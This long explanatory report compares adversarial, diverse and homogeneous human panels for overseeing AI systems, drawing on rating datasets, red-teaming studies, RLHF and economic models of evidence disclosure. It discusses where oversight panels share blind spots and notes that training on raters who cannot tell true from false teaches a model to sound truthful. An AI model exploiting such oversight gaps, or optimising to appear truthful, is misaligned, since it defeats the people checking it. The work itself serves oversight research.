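# Opposed and ideologically diverse human panels for overseeing AI behaviour

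## What these panels are and what counts as a caught failure

People judge AI systems both before and after release. Paid raters score a chatbot's answers, testers try to make it misbehave, and a few organisations keep standing boards to rule on hard cases. This report calls any such group a panel. Panel members often resemble one another, which has prompted a proposal to choose people who disagree, or who have something to gain from proving each other wrong, so that the panel catches failures a like-minded group would miss.

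It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. One question asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition on the grounds that execution gives nobody a second chance and that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence, and respondents judged it left-leaning (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). A Google model's answer gave the arguments on both sides, and respondents judged it neutral.

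Two raters could both read the Alibaba answer correctly and still disagree about whether it is a failure. One might flag it under the rule that a chatbot should not take sides on contested policy. The other might pass it because they think a chatbot should answer the question, give a reason and state nothing false. (Hall's respondents scored slant and were not asked to pass or fail answers.) A failure is an output or action that breaks the standard the panel applies, so the standard has to be set before failures can be identified.

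### Where people judge AI systems

Panel members mostly rate answers. A company shows them a prompt with one or more answers and asks whether an answer is harmful, or which is best. OpenAI, for instance, had members of the public rank four possible answers to each prompt, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In a follow-up, OpenAI also had participants score criteria for an answer from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

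Rating panels usually have three to five people per conversation, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) in *DICES Dataset*, a collection of safety ratings with far more raters per item. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations divided the raters almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". Small panels can miss such splits, because three raters drawn at random from an evenly divided group will all agree one time in four.

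A red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make an AI system fail to expose its weaknesses. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing, from directed evaluation, which picks a risk, defines a way to measure it and then measures it. Red teaming is usually closer to exploratory evaluation. Unlike raters, who can flag only what they are shown, red-teamers choose where to look, so they can miss a whole class of failures because none of them thought to test for it. *STAR* (2024) reports that most red-teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities.

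Standing boards are rarer. The best-known model is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on its platforms. In 2026, there was a public dispute about how to build something comparable for AI. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drew lessons from serving on that board, and the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) addressed AI developers. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleged that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed.

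### How raters' choices reach the model

Raters also shape the product, because developers train on what they choose. Human choices between AI responses are called preference data, and the usual way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers to the same prompt. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* that predicts those comparisons. Then the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In the standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

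$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in A's favour. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A, and the other 40 raters' preferences only make the gap narrower. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

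The choice of raters can affect how a trained model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of chatbot responses to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Keeping every rating, including disagreements, cut toxic output by roughly 53% more than reducing each item to a majority vote. The study measured the trained models' behaviour, so it doesn't show which group of raters was better at spotting failures.

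Training also tends to turn raters' weaknesses into the model's. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training teaches a model to sound truthful. A shared blind spot is a class of failures that no member of a group notices, and adding people with the same blind spot does not remove it.

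### Background, belief and interest

The word "diverse" covers at least three things that can come apart.

Background means a person's age, sex, ethnicity, country and profession. Researchers record it because doing so is easy. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues say they use demographics as proxies for social experiences they cannot measure directly. The proxy sometimes works, as in a study cited by *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), where members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

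A person's beliefs are what they take to be true or right. Background predicts beliefs only loosely, so the members of a panel drawn from ten countries can still share one opinion about the death penalty.

Interest is what a person stands to gain or lose from the verdict. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) argues that red teams inside companies may never recommend blocking a release because doing so conflicts with their interests. Outside teams are more likely to recommend it but often have no power to make it happen. A red team of employees from every nationality and political persuasion would have the same conflict, since they would all still work for the company that wants to launch. But two lawyers who grew up on the same street and vote the same way will check each other's evidence closely once they have opposing clients.

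This report compares three kinds of panel. Members of a homogeneous panel share the background or outlook that bears on the judgement. Members of a diverse panel are chosen to differ in background or outlook, but they have no opposing interests or assigned sides. An adversarial panel has members with opposing interests, or members whom the organiser has assigned to opposing sides. Five conservatives and five liberals who rate answers separately make a diverse panel, even if they would dislike each other. The panel becomes adversarial if the organiser pays each side for errors it finds in the other's verdicts.

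### Finding a failure and ruling on it

Noticing that something is wrong with an output and deciding whether it breaks the standard are different jobs, and people can do one well and the other badly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' answers showed that they often doubted the planted errors, yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI rating was wrong, against 17% where it was right.

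Red-teamers have the reverse problem, because they have an output but don't agree on whether it counts as a failure. Practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) were unsure whether a response is harmful as soon as the model engages with a dangerous request, or only if it gives accurate information that somebody could use. One remarked that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.) Changing who sits on the panel might well help it find more potential failures without helping it decide which ones count, or might make that decision harder.

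The kind of failure matters as much. Anyone with enough time and access can check some failures, such as an invented court case or code that deletes the wrong file. Others depend on values, such as the death penalty answer. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that "there is no ground truth" on contested political questions of this sort. Weidinger and colleagues argue more generally that evaluators always judge results against a normative baseline, such as "fair" or "safe enough", which somebody has to choose. Many cases mix the two kinds. A chemist can check whether instructions for making a poison would work, but how much detail a chatbot may give a worried parent depends on values.

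### Counting what a panel catches

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the panel as a whole flags. A false alarm is an acceptable output that the panel flags as a failure. The experts in *EduPanel*, counted individually, caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

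A catch rate and a false-alarm rate each mean little without the other, since a panel that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. The automated judge behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) was tuned to miss few hazardous responses. It misses 16.4% of them and in exchange flags 37.9% of the safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 responses were hazardous, the judge would catch about 42 and raise about 360 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A human panel that flags a response whenever any one member objects can also raise too many false alarms, and a comparison that reports only its catches would hide them.

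Both measures also need a reference that establishes which outputs really were failures. Planted errors provide one. For value-laden failures, the reference is often another panel's majority vote. If that panel has the same blind spot as the panel being tested, the failures both miss are not counted, and a lone dissenter who notices one is recorded as raising a false alarm.

Inter-rater reliability is a separate measure, of agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. One widely used version is Krippendorff's alpha:

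$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between raters on the same items, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the ratings across items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose two raters both pass three answers, both flag a fourth, and split on a fifth. Observed disagreement is 1/5, or 0.2. The pool holds ten ratings, seven "pass" and three "flag", so two ratings drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 7 × 3)/(10 × 9), or about 0.47. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.47, or about 0.57. If the raters instead both pass four answers and split on the fifth, they still agree on 80% of the answers, but the pool now has nine passes and one flag. Expected disagreement falls to (2 × 9 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 0.2, and alpha is 0. When failures are rare, raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree,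 so their agreement shows very little.

Measured agreement between raters judging AI output can be low even when they share a political label. In the study by Ali and colleagues, alpha for toxicity ratings was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A high alpha would not prove that the ratings were accurate, because raters with a shared blind spot can agree with each other while missing the same failures.

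### The rival proposals and the missing experiment

Supporters of three approaches disagree about how to raise the catch rate. Supporters of opposed parties hold that people search hardest for a fault when they gain by finding it. Supporters of varied viewpoints hold that people with different experiences and convictions overlook different things, so together they miss less. Supporters of trained raters reply that much disagreement comes from vague instructions and uneven skill, and that teaching all raters one standard helps more than choosing different raters.

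To test which kind of panel works best, researchers could give adversarial, diverse and homogeneous panels the same AI outputs, including some known failures, and count the failures each panel catches and the false alarms it raises. The panels would need to have the same size, pay, training and voting rule. No published study appears to have done this with human panels, or even to have compared adversarial panels with homogeneous ones.

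The closest study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). After exclusions, its analysis covered 507 people with no expertise in the subjects. Each chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false. The sample was balanced so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the debate condition, participants then read an exchange between two copies of an AI model, one arguing for each statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several people's answers,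 weighted by how confident each person was, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

That is evidence for opposition between advocates. The people judging had no opposed interests, and they were ruling on scientific facts rather than a chatbot's misbehaviour. Carro and colleagues compared diverse with homogeneous panels, but all the judges were AIs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels of different models. In panels made of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be noise. The diverse panels also had varied demographic personas, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the persona. Nobody knows whether seven copies of one model resemble seven like-minded people.

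The rest of the evidence comes from related settings, each missing something that a direct test would have. Courtroom experiments have opposing sides but no AI. Rating datasets contain real AI answers, but the raters work alone and have no stake in the outcome. Red-team studies show who finds which failures, often without counting the failures that everyone missed. Research on politically mixed groups includes people with opposing beliefs, though mostly in other kinds of work. Standing boards handle real cases, but there is no matching board of like-minded members to compare them with.

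## The case for panels of opposed parties

The best arguments for using opposed parties to find the truth come from lawyers and economists writing about courts. Legal systems gather facts in two broad ways. Under adversarial procedure, opposed parties collect the evidence and present it to a passive judge. Under inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral investigator collects it. In overseeing a chatbot, adversarial procedure might mean that the developer and a challenger each bring evidence to someone with no stake in the outcome, while inquisitorial procedure would have an independent reviewer both gather the evidence and judge it.

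### Why a lone investigator may stop too early

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that a person investigating alone tends to settle on a theory too soon. Nobody can search evidence without some idea of what to look for, so the investigator forms one. Once the case starts to look familiar, the investigator labels it and interprets later evidence according to that label.

Suppose a reviewer is examining a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous dieting advice. In the first few transcripts, users had tricked the chatbot with a jailbreak, so the reviewer blames jailbreaks for the whole problem. Someone acting for the teenager's family would look for conversations in which nobody had tricked it.

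Fuller's remedy was to assign each rival theory to someone who wants it to win. These advocates don't have to be open-minded, and the judge can hold off deciding because someone else is arguing for each theory. This fits his wider account in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978), which concludes that adjudication is defined by the parties presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, rather than by the presence of a judge.

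His claim about lone investigators describes human habits, and it doesn't quite establish that the two people need opposing interests. A second neutral reviewer who started from a different theory might do as well. The economic models make a stronger case for opposition because they include what each person gains by finding or revealing something.

### Rivals who know the same facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) assume that people already have the evidence and can hide it but not forge it.

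Even one self-interested party may reveal everything if the judge is sceptical enough. Suppose a developer has a safety score for its chatbot, anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the panel knows that the score exists. If the developer keeps quiet, the panel might guess 50, so a developer with a score above 50 would do better to publish it. But then silence implies a score below 50, with an average of 25, so a developer above 25 should publish too, and so on down to 0. Economists call this unravelling. It stops if the developer might have no score, because silence then has an innocent explanation, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) point out in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*.

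Unravelling also depends on a judge who draws the right conclusion from silence. A rival helps most when the judge is less sophisticated and learns only what somebody shows them. If the chatbot did badly on the test, the developer will hide the result, but a challenger who has the same result will want to show it. Every relevant fact helps one side or the other, so one of them will reveal it, whether or not the judge understands their motives.

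This result requires both sides to be perfectly informed, according to the summary of it in *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002). An outside challenger who can only type questions into a public chatbot is far from perfectly informed.

### Unequal parties and the burden of proof

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two biased parties, who may know different amounts. Although Shin assumes that the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure still does strictly better, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on one party and rule against it if neither party proves anything.

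In a simple example, a user complains that a chatbot leaked her data, and the complaint is as likely to be true as false. The developer has a 90% chance of being able to prove what happened, the user has a 30% chance, and a neutral investigator has a 60% chance, the average of the two.

The neutral investigator finds nothing 40% of the time and has to guess, so 20% of rulings are wrong. If the parties present the evidence instead, each shows only proof that helps its own side. When there was no leak, the developer can usually prove it, so if neither side presents any proof, the arbitrator should suspect a leak and rule against the developer. That ruling is wrong only if there was no leak and the developer lacked proof, which is 5% of all cases.

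The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. In this example, putting the burden of proof on the user would produce a wrong ruling whenever there was a leak she couldn't prove. That would happen 35% of the time, which is much worse than having no parties.

In the 1997 version of *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin adds that improving an interested party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own information does not. In the example, which shows a simple version of this, raising the user's chance of finding proof from 30% to 80% changes nothing because the arbitrator already relies on the developer's silence. The user's evidence starts to reduce errors only when she becomes better informed than the developer.

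Shin's comparison is less generous to the neutral investigator than it may sound, because the investigator only matches the average party and doesn't have all the information the two parties hold between them. A neutral investigator who could search both the developer's and the user's records would find nothing only 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7) and would be wrong in 3.5% of cases, compared with 5% under the adversarial process. Iossa and Palumbo similarly give their investigator two independent looks at the evidence and each party one, and assume the investigator always reports truthfully. If each look has a 50% chance of finding proof, the investigator reports proof 75% of the time. The parties produce it only 50% of the time, because they hide the half of what they find that helps the other side.

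Iossa and Palumbo also find an advantage for partisans when the decision maker may be biased or corrupt. In their model, the losing party can appeal. Each party knows that its opponent has been hiding information, so it has more reason to look for evidence that the decision was wrong. This advantage is greatest when the decision maker has wide discretion. When fixed rules already limit that discretion, the neutral investigator's fuller reporting is more valuable.

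### Paying people to look on both sides

In the models so far, evidence arrives without effort, but in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) people must work to find it. Tirole had already asked why governments employ officials to pursue conflicting goals when a government might be expected to act as one. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, suggests that advocates for particular interests produce information about the pros and cons of a policy. He also warns that it may be against an official's own interest to balance two goals as instructed. The same could be true of a reviewer told to make sure a chatbot is both cautious and useful.

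Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the assumptions behind the 1999 model. Put in terms of a chatbot, they look like this:

- A company has released a chatbot to a small trial group. It can withdraw the chatbot, release it to everyone or keep the trial going.
- There may be a serious fault that counts in favour of withdrawal, and there may be a large benefit that counts in favour of full release. Each exists with probability α, independently of the other.
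- Searching for either one costs *K* in effort, which nobody can verify. If the fault or benefit exists, the search finds hard evidence of it with probability *q*. The overall chance of success is therefore *x* = α*q*.
- Evidence on one side only leads to a change. Evidence on both sides, or on neither, means that the trial continues.
- Contracts can reward people only for the final decision. The company can see the evidence, but a court enforcing the contract could not verify it. Pay cannot be negative, and nobody minds risk.

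Suppose the company hires one advocate for withdrawal and one for full release, and pays each a bonus *w* if the decision goes their way. The advocate for withdrawal wins if she finds a fault and her opponent finds no benefit, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). She will search if

$$x(1-x)w \ge K$$

and the advocate for release faces the same condition.

Now suppose the company hires one investigator instead and pays him *w* for either change. If he searches one side, his chance of a bonus is *x*. If he searches both, it is 2*x*(1 − *x*), because two finds cancel out. The condition for doing the second search follows from the same assumptions:

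$$2x(1-x)w - 2K \ge xw - K, \quad \text{or} \quad x(1-2x)w \ge K$$

Say that the fault and the benefit each exist half the time, that a search finds them 80% of the time if they do, and that a search costs $100 in effort. Then *x* is 0.4. A bonus of about $417 is enough for each advocate, who wins it 24% of the time and so earns $100 on average, just covering the effort. The company gets both searches for an expected $200. The lone investigator's position is different:

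| What he searches | Chance of a bonus | Average gain after effort, $417 bonus | Average gain after effort, $1,250 bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither side | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One side | 40% | $67 | $400 |
| Both sides | 48% | $0 | $400 |

A single investigator offered a $417 bonus searches for evidence on one side and stops. Searching the other side would raise his chance of being paid by only eight percentage points, because what he finds there may cancel what he already has. The bonus must reach $1,250 before he will search both sides, which brings the expected payment to $600, three times that for the advocates. If *x*, the chance that a search finds evidence, were 0.5 or higher, no bonus would work. Paying him when the trial continues wouldn't help either, because he could collect that money without searching.

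This is probably the best argument for opposed parties, and unlike Fuller's, it assumes nothing about human psychology except that people dislike unpaid work. It relies heavily on the rule that pay can depend only on the decision. If the company could write a contract that paid $250 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would search both sides for an expected $200, and the advocates would have no advantage. A contract like that is realistic for failures that anyone can check, such as an invented court case. It is much harder to write when people can recognise a bad answer but could not have defined it beforehand.

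Opposed advocates may be cheaper even when a contract can cover the evidence. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) extends the model to such contracts and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates.

The two tasks also have to conflict strongly enough for two people to cost less than one. Kusterer's doctoral dissertation analyses a related model in which a merchant pays sales staff according to which of two products sell. Suppose each product sells 40% of the time without promotion, promoting it adds 40 percentage points, and each promotion costs $100 in effort. If the products are unrelated, his formulas give an expected wage bill of $267 for one person promoting both and $400 for two people. One person is cheaper because the same bonus can motivate both efforts. But if promoting either product cuts the other's chance of selling by 30 percentage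 points, one person costs $556 and two cost $217. A company checking its chatbot for insults and for broken code might therefore save money by giving both jobs to one reviewer. It would have more reason to hire two opposed reviewers if one looked for signs that the chatbot refuses too much and the other for signs that it refuses too little.

Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two rounds and show that advocates become expensive if both search at once. If one advocate finds evidence in the first round, the other can at best restore the status quo. She will keep searching only if the contract pays her for that outcome too, which means she sometimes gets paid for doing nothing. With the numbers above, each advocate would earn about $590 more than her effort was worth. If one side goes first, the company can set the second side's bonus after seeing what the first has found. With one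 round of searching each, the surplus disappears, but each side searches less than before. With two rounds each, the search is as thorough as before and the surplus falls to about $200, but the decision takes longer. For a chatbot, a challenger could present its evidence first, and the developer could then have a fixed period to answer.

### When rivals search less or mislead the judge

Adding another expert, even one on the opposite side, can make every expert do less research. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) find this in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, which models experts who pay for their own research, can hide what they find, and care only about what the decision maker ends up believing. In their model, a decision maker may do better with a single biased expert than with several.

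A rival's evidence partly makes up for evidence that an expert fails to produce. Suppose the developer of a safe chatbot skips a costly test. Without that evidence, the panel puts the chance that the chatbot is safe at 30%. A successful test would have raised this to 100%, so skipping it leaves the estimate 70 percentage points lower. Now add a challenger who can prove the danger in half of all dangerous chatbots. This chatbot is safe, so the challenger has no danger to prove, and the panel raises its estimate to about 46%. Skipping the test now leaves the estimate only 54 points lower.

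That result and the argument for advocates can both be right because they assume different incentives. Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision maker promise bonuses in advance that are large enough to keep both sides searching. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the experts' stakes are fixed and nobody adjusts their pay. People hired to challenge a chatbot look more like Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, while activists or competitors who volunteer to scrutinise it look more like Kartik and colleagues' experts.

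Kartik and colleagues (2026) study parties that already hold evidence, and find that the effect of adding a rival depends on whether it is costly to disclose evidence or to hide it. Disclosure can be costly because lawyers have to sort and redact documents, and publication may give away trade secrets. Each party then discloses less when it has a rival, because it expects the rival's messages to correct some of the decision maker's mistaken belief anyway. The decision maker can end up worse off, even if the two parties have opposing interests. Hiding evidence can also be costly, for instance if whistleblowers expose it and a regulator imposes a fine. (Honda paid $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.) A party then discloses more when it has a rival, because it expects the rival's messages to undo much of the benefit of hiding evidence. In their model,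 an additional party always helps the decision maker when hiding is costly.

A developer that must hand over everything it finds could have no reason to run tests, as *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) explains. Before a test, the possible good and bad news balance out on average, so a developer that must publish every result cannot expect the test to improve the panel's opinion. Some freedom to hide results gives it a reason to test, and can even lead to more information reaching the panel. A rule that punishes hiding therefore works better alongside a rule about which tests a developer must run.

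Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica show that competition between people trying to persuade can fail to inform when no party can reveal more on its own. For example, a fault might show up only when somebody compares a developer's internal log with a record held by an outside company. Neither document is informative by itself, so if neither side expects the other to publish, neither gains by publishing, and the panel learns nothing. A single reviewer with both documents could find the fault quickly.

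The parties may also attack each other's evidence even when nothing is wrong with it. Claude Fluet and Thomas Lanzi model cross-examination as an attempt to convince the decision maker that an opponent is being deceitful, and they find that without safeguards it can make verdicts worse. A challenger who brings fifty accurate transcripts and one with the wrong date might lose the panel's trust over the date. An obvious safeguard would be to let the judge decide which attacks are worth hearing.

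Even honest evidence can mislead if each side picks its most favourable example. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on the two sides' most extreme evidence with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and finds that neither always does better. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 on nine tests and 10 on the tenth. Its average is 82, but a judge who saw only the best and worst results and split the difference would put it at 50. That is a poor estimate of how the chatbot usually behaves, but for someone trying to find its worst failure, the score of 10 is much more useful than the average.

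### Who would oppose whom over an AI system

The developer is the obvious party on one side, as it usually has the most information and the most to lose. The other side could be people the system has harmed, a competitor, an insurer who would have to pay for accidents, or a team the panel's organiser pays to find faults. They would not all look for the same things. A competitor gains from any ruling against the developer, justified or not, so it could raise many false alarms. An insurer would look hard for failures that lead to claims but might ignore a chatbot that misleads people about an election.

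The same gap appears when the opposition is political. A conservative and a liberal group would each have reason to look for answers slanted against them, such as the one-sided death penalty answer in Hall's study. Neither would gain much by reporting an answer that flattered both groups or harmed only people in another country. Opposed parties reliably expose a fact only if it helps at least one of them, so an organiser has to ask whose interests no party represents. Some people would have no advocate unless the organiser paid for one. Experiments could test whether an advocate assigned a side searches as hard as one who believes in it.

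The challenger's access to information matters at least as much as its identity. A challenger with only a public chat window cannot reveal a failed internal test, because it doesn't know the test took place. The organiser could give it the same logs and test results the developer has, which would bring the contest closer to the one Milgrom and Roberts describe. If the developer won't share them, Shin's argument would support putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that a missing safety test counts against release. Secure access to confidential material would also make disclosure less risky for the developer by keeping trade secrets from competitors.

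A panel of opposed parties needs a way to fund the challenger. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the parties' own wealth limits how much they can investigate. The inquisitorial procedure may therefore still be better, because the state controls the whole budget. A large AI company could outspend an advocacy group many times over. If the company paid its challenger directly, it could choose a weak one or drop one that was too successful. A levy on developers, spent by an independent body that also set the challengers' bonuses, would avoid both problems, but it would give that body a good deal of power over what the challengers looked for.

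Opposition also raises the catch rate less than its supporters sometimes suggest. With one advocate on each side, only one looks for failures. The other looks for reasons to keep or expand the system, which may prevent false alarms but will not find a missed fault. In the numerical example, the advocate for withdrawal finds 80% of the faults. Two people who both looked for faults, each with an independent 80% chance of finding any given one, would find 96%. An organiser who cared only about catching failures might prefer to pay both people for each fault they find, provided somebody could verify the faults.

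If both sides have the same blind spot, neither will find the faults in it, and the judge may end up too confident. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious fault, and believes that the challenger would find it 80% of the time. When the challenger reports nothing, the panel should reduce its estimate to about 17%. But if neither the challenger nor the developer knows how to look for that kind of fault, the lack of a report is not evidence against it, and the chance is still 50%. A higher bonus would only pay for more searching in the same places, so the organiser would need somebody who knows to look elsewhere.

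## The case for varied viewpoints, and how the voting rule decides it

People with different experience notice different things, even when they gain nothing by proving each other wrong. A nurse who reads a chatbot's advice about a heavy cold may see that two of the recommended medicines contain paracetamol. An accountant probably won't, but may do better with an answer about tax. Across a mixed batch of answers, a nurse and an accountant should miss less than two nurses would.

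A hypothetical panel of four people can illustrate how much this might matter. Suppose each member working alone catches half of all failures, but the panel is homogeneous and all four share a blind spot covering 30% of failures. Each must then catch 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of the rest, and miss the other 29% through tiredness or haste. If one member's flag is enough, the panel misses a failure outside the blind spot only when all four lapse at once. If lapses are independent, the probability of that is 0.286⁴, or under 1%. The panel therefore catches 0.7 × 0.993, or about 70%, of all failures. Adding more members with the same blind spot could not raise this above 70%.

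Now make the panel mixed. Two members share one 30% blind spot, the other two share a different one, and the blind spots do not overlap. For 60% of failures, one pair is blind and the other can see. The pair that can see catches the failure unless both members lapse, so its chance is 1 − 0.286², or 0.918. All four can see the remaining 40%, and they catch 0.993 of it, as before. The mixed panel's catch rate is

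$$0.6 \times 0.918 + 0.4 \times 0.993 \approx 0.95$$

Members of the mixed panel are individually no better at catching failures than members of the homogeneous panel. The mixed panel would still match the homogeneous one if each of its members, working alone, caught only 26% of failures instead of 50%.

### Hong and Page's problem-solvers

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, give the best-known formal argument that variety can matter more than skill. They placed 2,000 possible solutions to a problem on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem-solver has three step lengths. One with lengths 1, 4 and 11, for example, checks the solutions that many steps clockwise from its current position, in that order. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of the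 three checks finds one. In a group, when one member gets stuck, the next takes over from that point, and the group stops only when nobody can improve on the current solution.

In a typical run with step lengths of up to 12, the ten best individuals scored 87.1 on average, and ten chosen at random scored 85.6. As groups, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. Over 50 trials, the best groups averaged 92.56 and the random groups 94.53. The best individuals tended to use the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, just as a panel that acts when any one member raises a flag misses a failure only if every member misses it. With twenty members in each group, the gap shrank from about two points to about one, because the twenty best were more varied than the ten best.

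Many teams do best by choosing the best individuals. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a relay team, for which a coach should obviously pick the fastest runners. He credits Hong and Page with showing that this rule is not true by definition for every team. A skilled rater adds little if colleagues already catch the same failures, whereas a fast runner is just as useful whoever else is running.

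In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that different tools can also achieve more together than separately. In a red team, for example, one member might discover that a chatbot will discuss a dangerous subject inside a short story, and another might turn the story into working instructions. Raters who score answers separately cannot build on each other's work this way, so they get only the simpler benefit of missing different things.

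Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It makes four main assumptions:

- Nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- No problem-solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One problem-solver has a higher average score than any other.

The theorem then assumes that problem-solvers are drawn at random from the pool, which can supply any number of copies of each. It states that, with probability 1, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group made up of the best performers from a bigger draw. A large enough random group will include, for each sticking point, someone who can get past it. If the bigger draw is large enough, the group of best performers will consist entirely of copies of the single best problem-solver, who sometimes fails.

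### Thompson's objection and the replies

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, thought the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014) gives a counterexample with two equally good second-best solutions. Some problem-solvers move from one to the other, which technically satisfies the third assumption, but none gets closer to the best solution. Requiring every solution to have a different value repairs the theorem.

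Her more serious complaint is that the theorem relies on copies of the same problem-solver. Suppose the pool contains six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by throwing the die fifty times will almost certainly include all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with its best member, after assuming that the whole pool together always succeeds and that one member alone sometimes fails. A real employer cannot hire copies of the best applicant, and fifty similar people would not behave like one person, because they could divide up the work.

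Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but found evidence against diversity as its cause. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups should have done best, but the groups she built with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She also pointed out that the score only counts the positions at which two lists of step lengths differ. To mock the argument, she said one could just as well call the score hostility and advise employers to hire people who dislike each other. For the same reason, the model can't help anyone choose between a diverse panel and an adversarial one.

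*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the replies. Page and others accepted the repair about ties. Kuehn argued that the remaining objections did little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Later work also found diverse groups that regularly beat random ones. Part of the trouble was Hong and Page's diversity score, which treats the step lengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though both problem-solvers check the same three distances. A group can therefore get a perfect score while covering very little of the available range. Singer proposed measuring how much of that range the group covers, which is closer to what matters for a panel with blind spots.

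Romaniega still objects to the theorem in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). Hong and Page had introduced their result with the example of an employer who can hire either twenty high scorers or twenty random people from 1,000 applicants. Romaniega shows that the theorem does not compare those two groups, for much the same reason as in Thompson's die example. To show that the choice of assumptions determines which group wins, he constructs an "ability trumps diversity" theorem in the same framework, partly by allowing members of the diverse group to undo each other's work. He attaches no social meaning to his own theorem and still considers diversity important.

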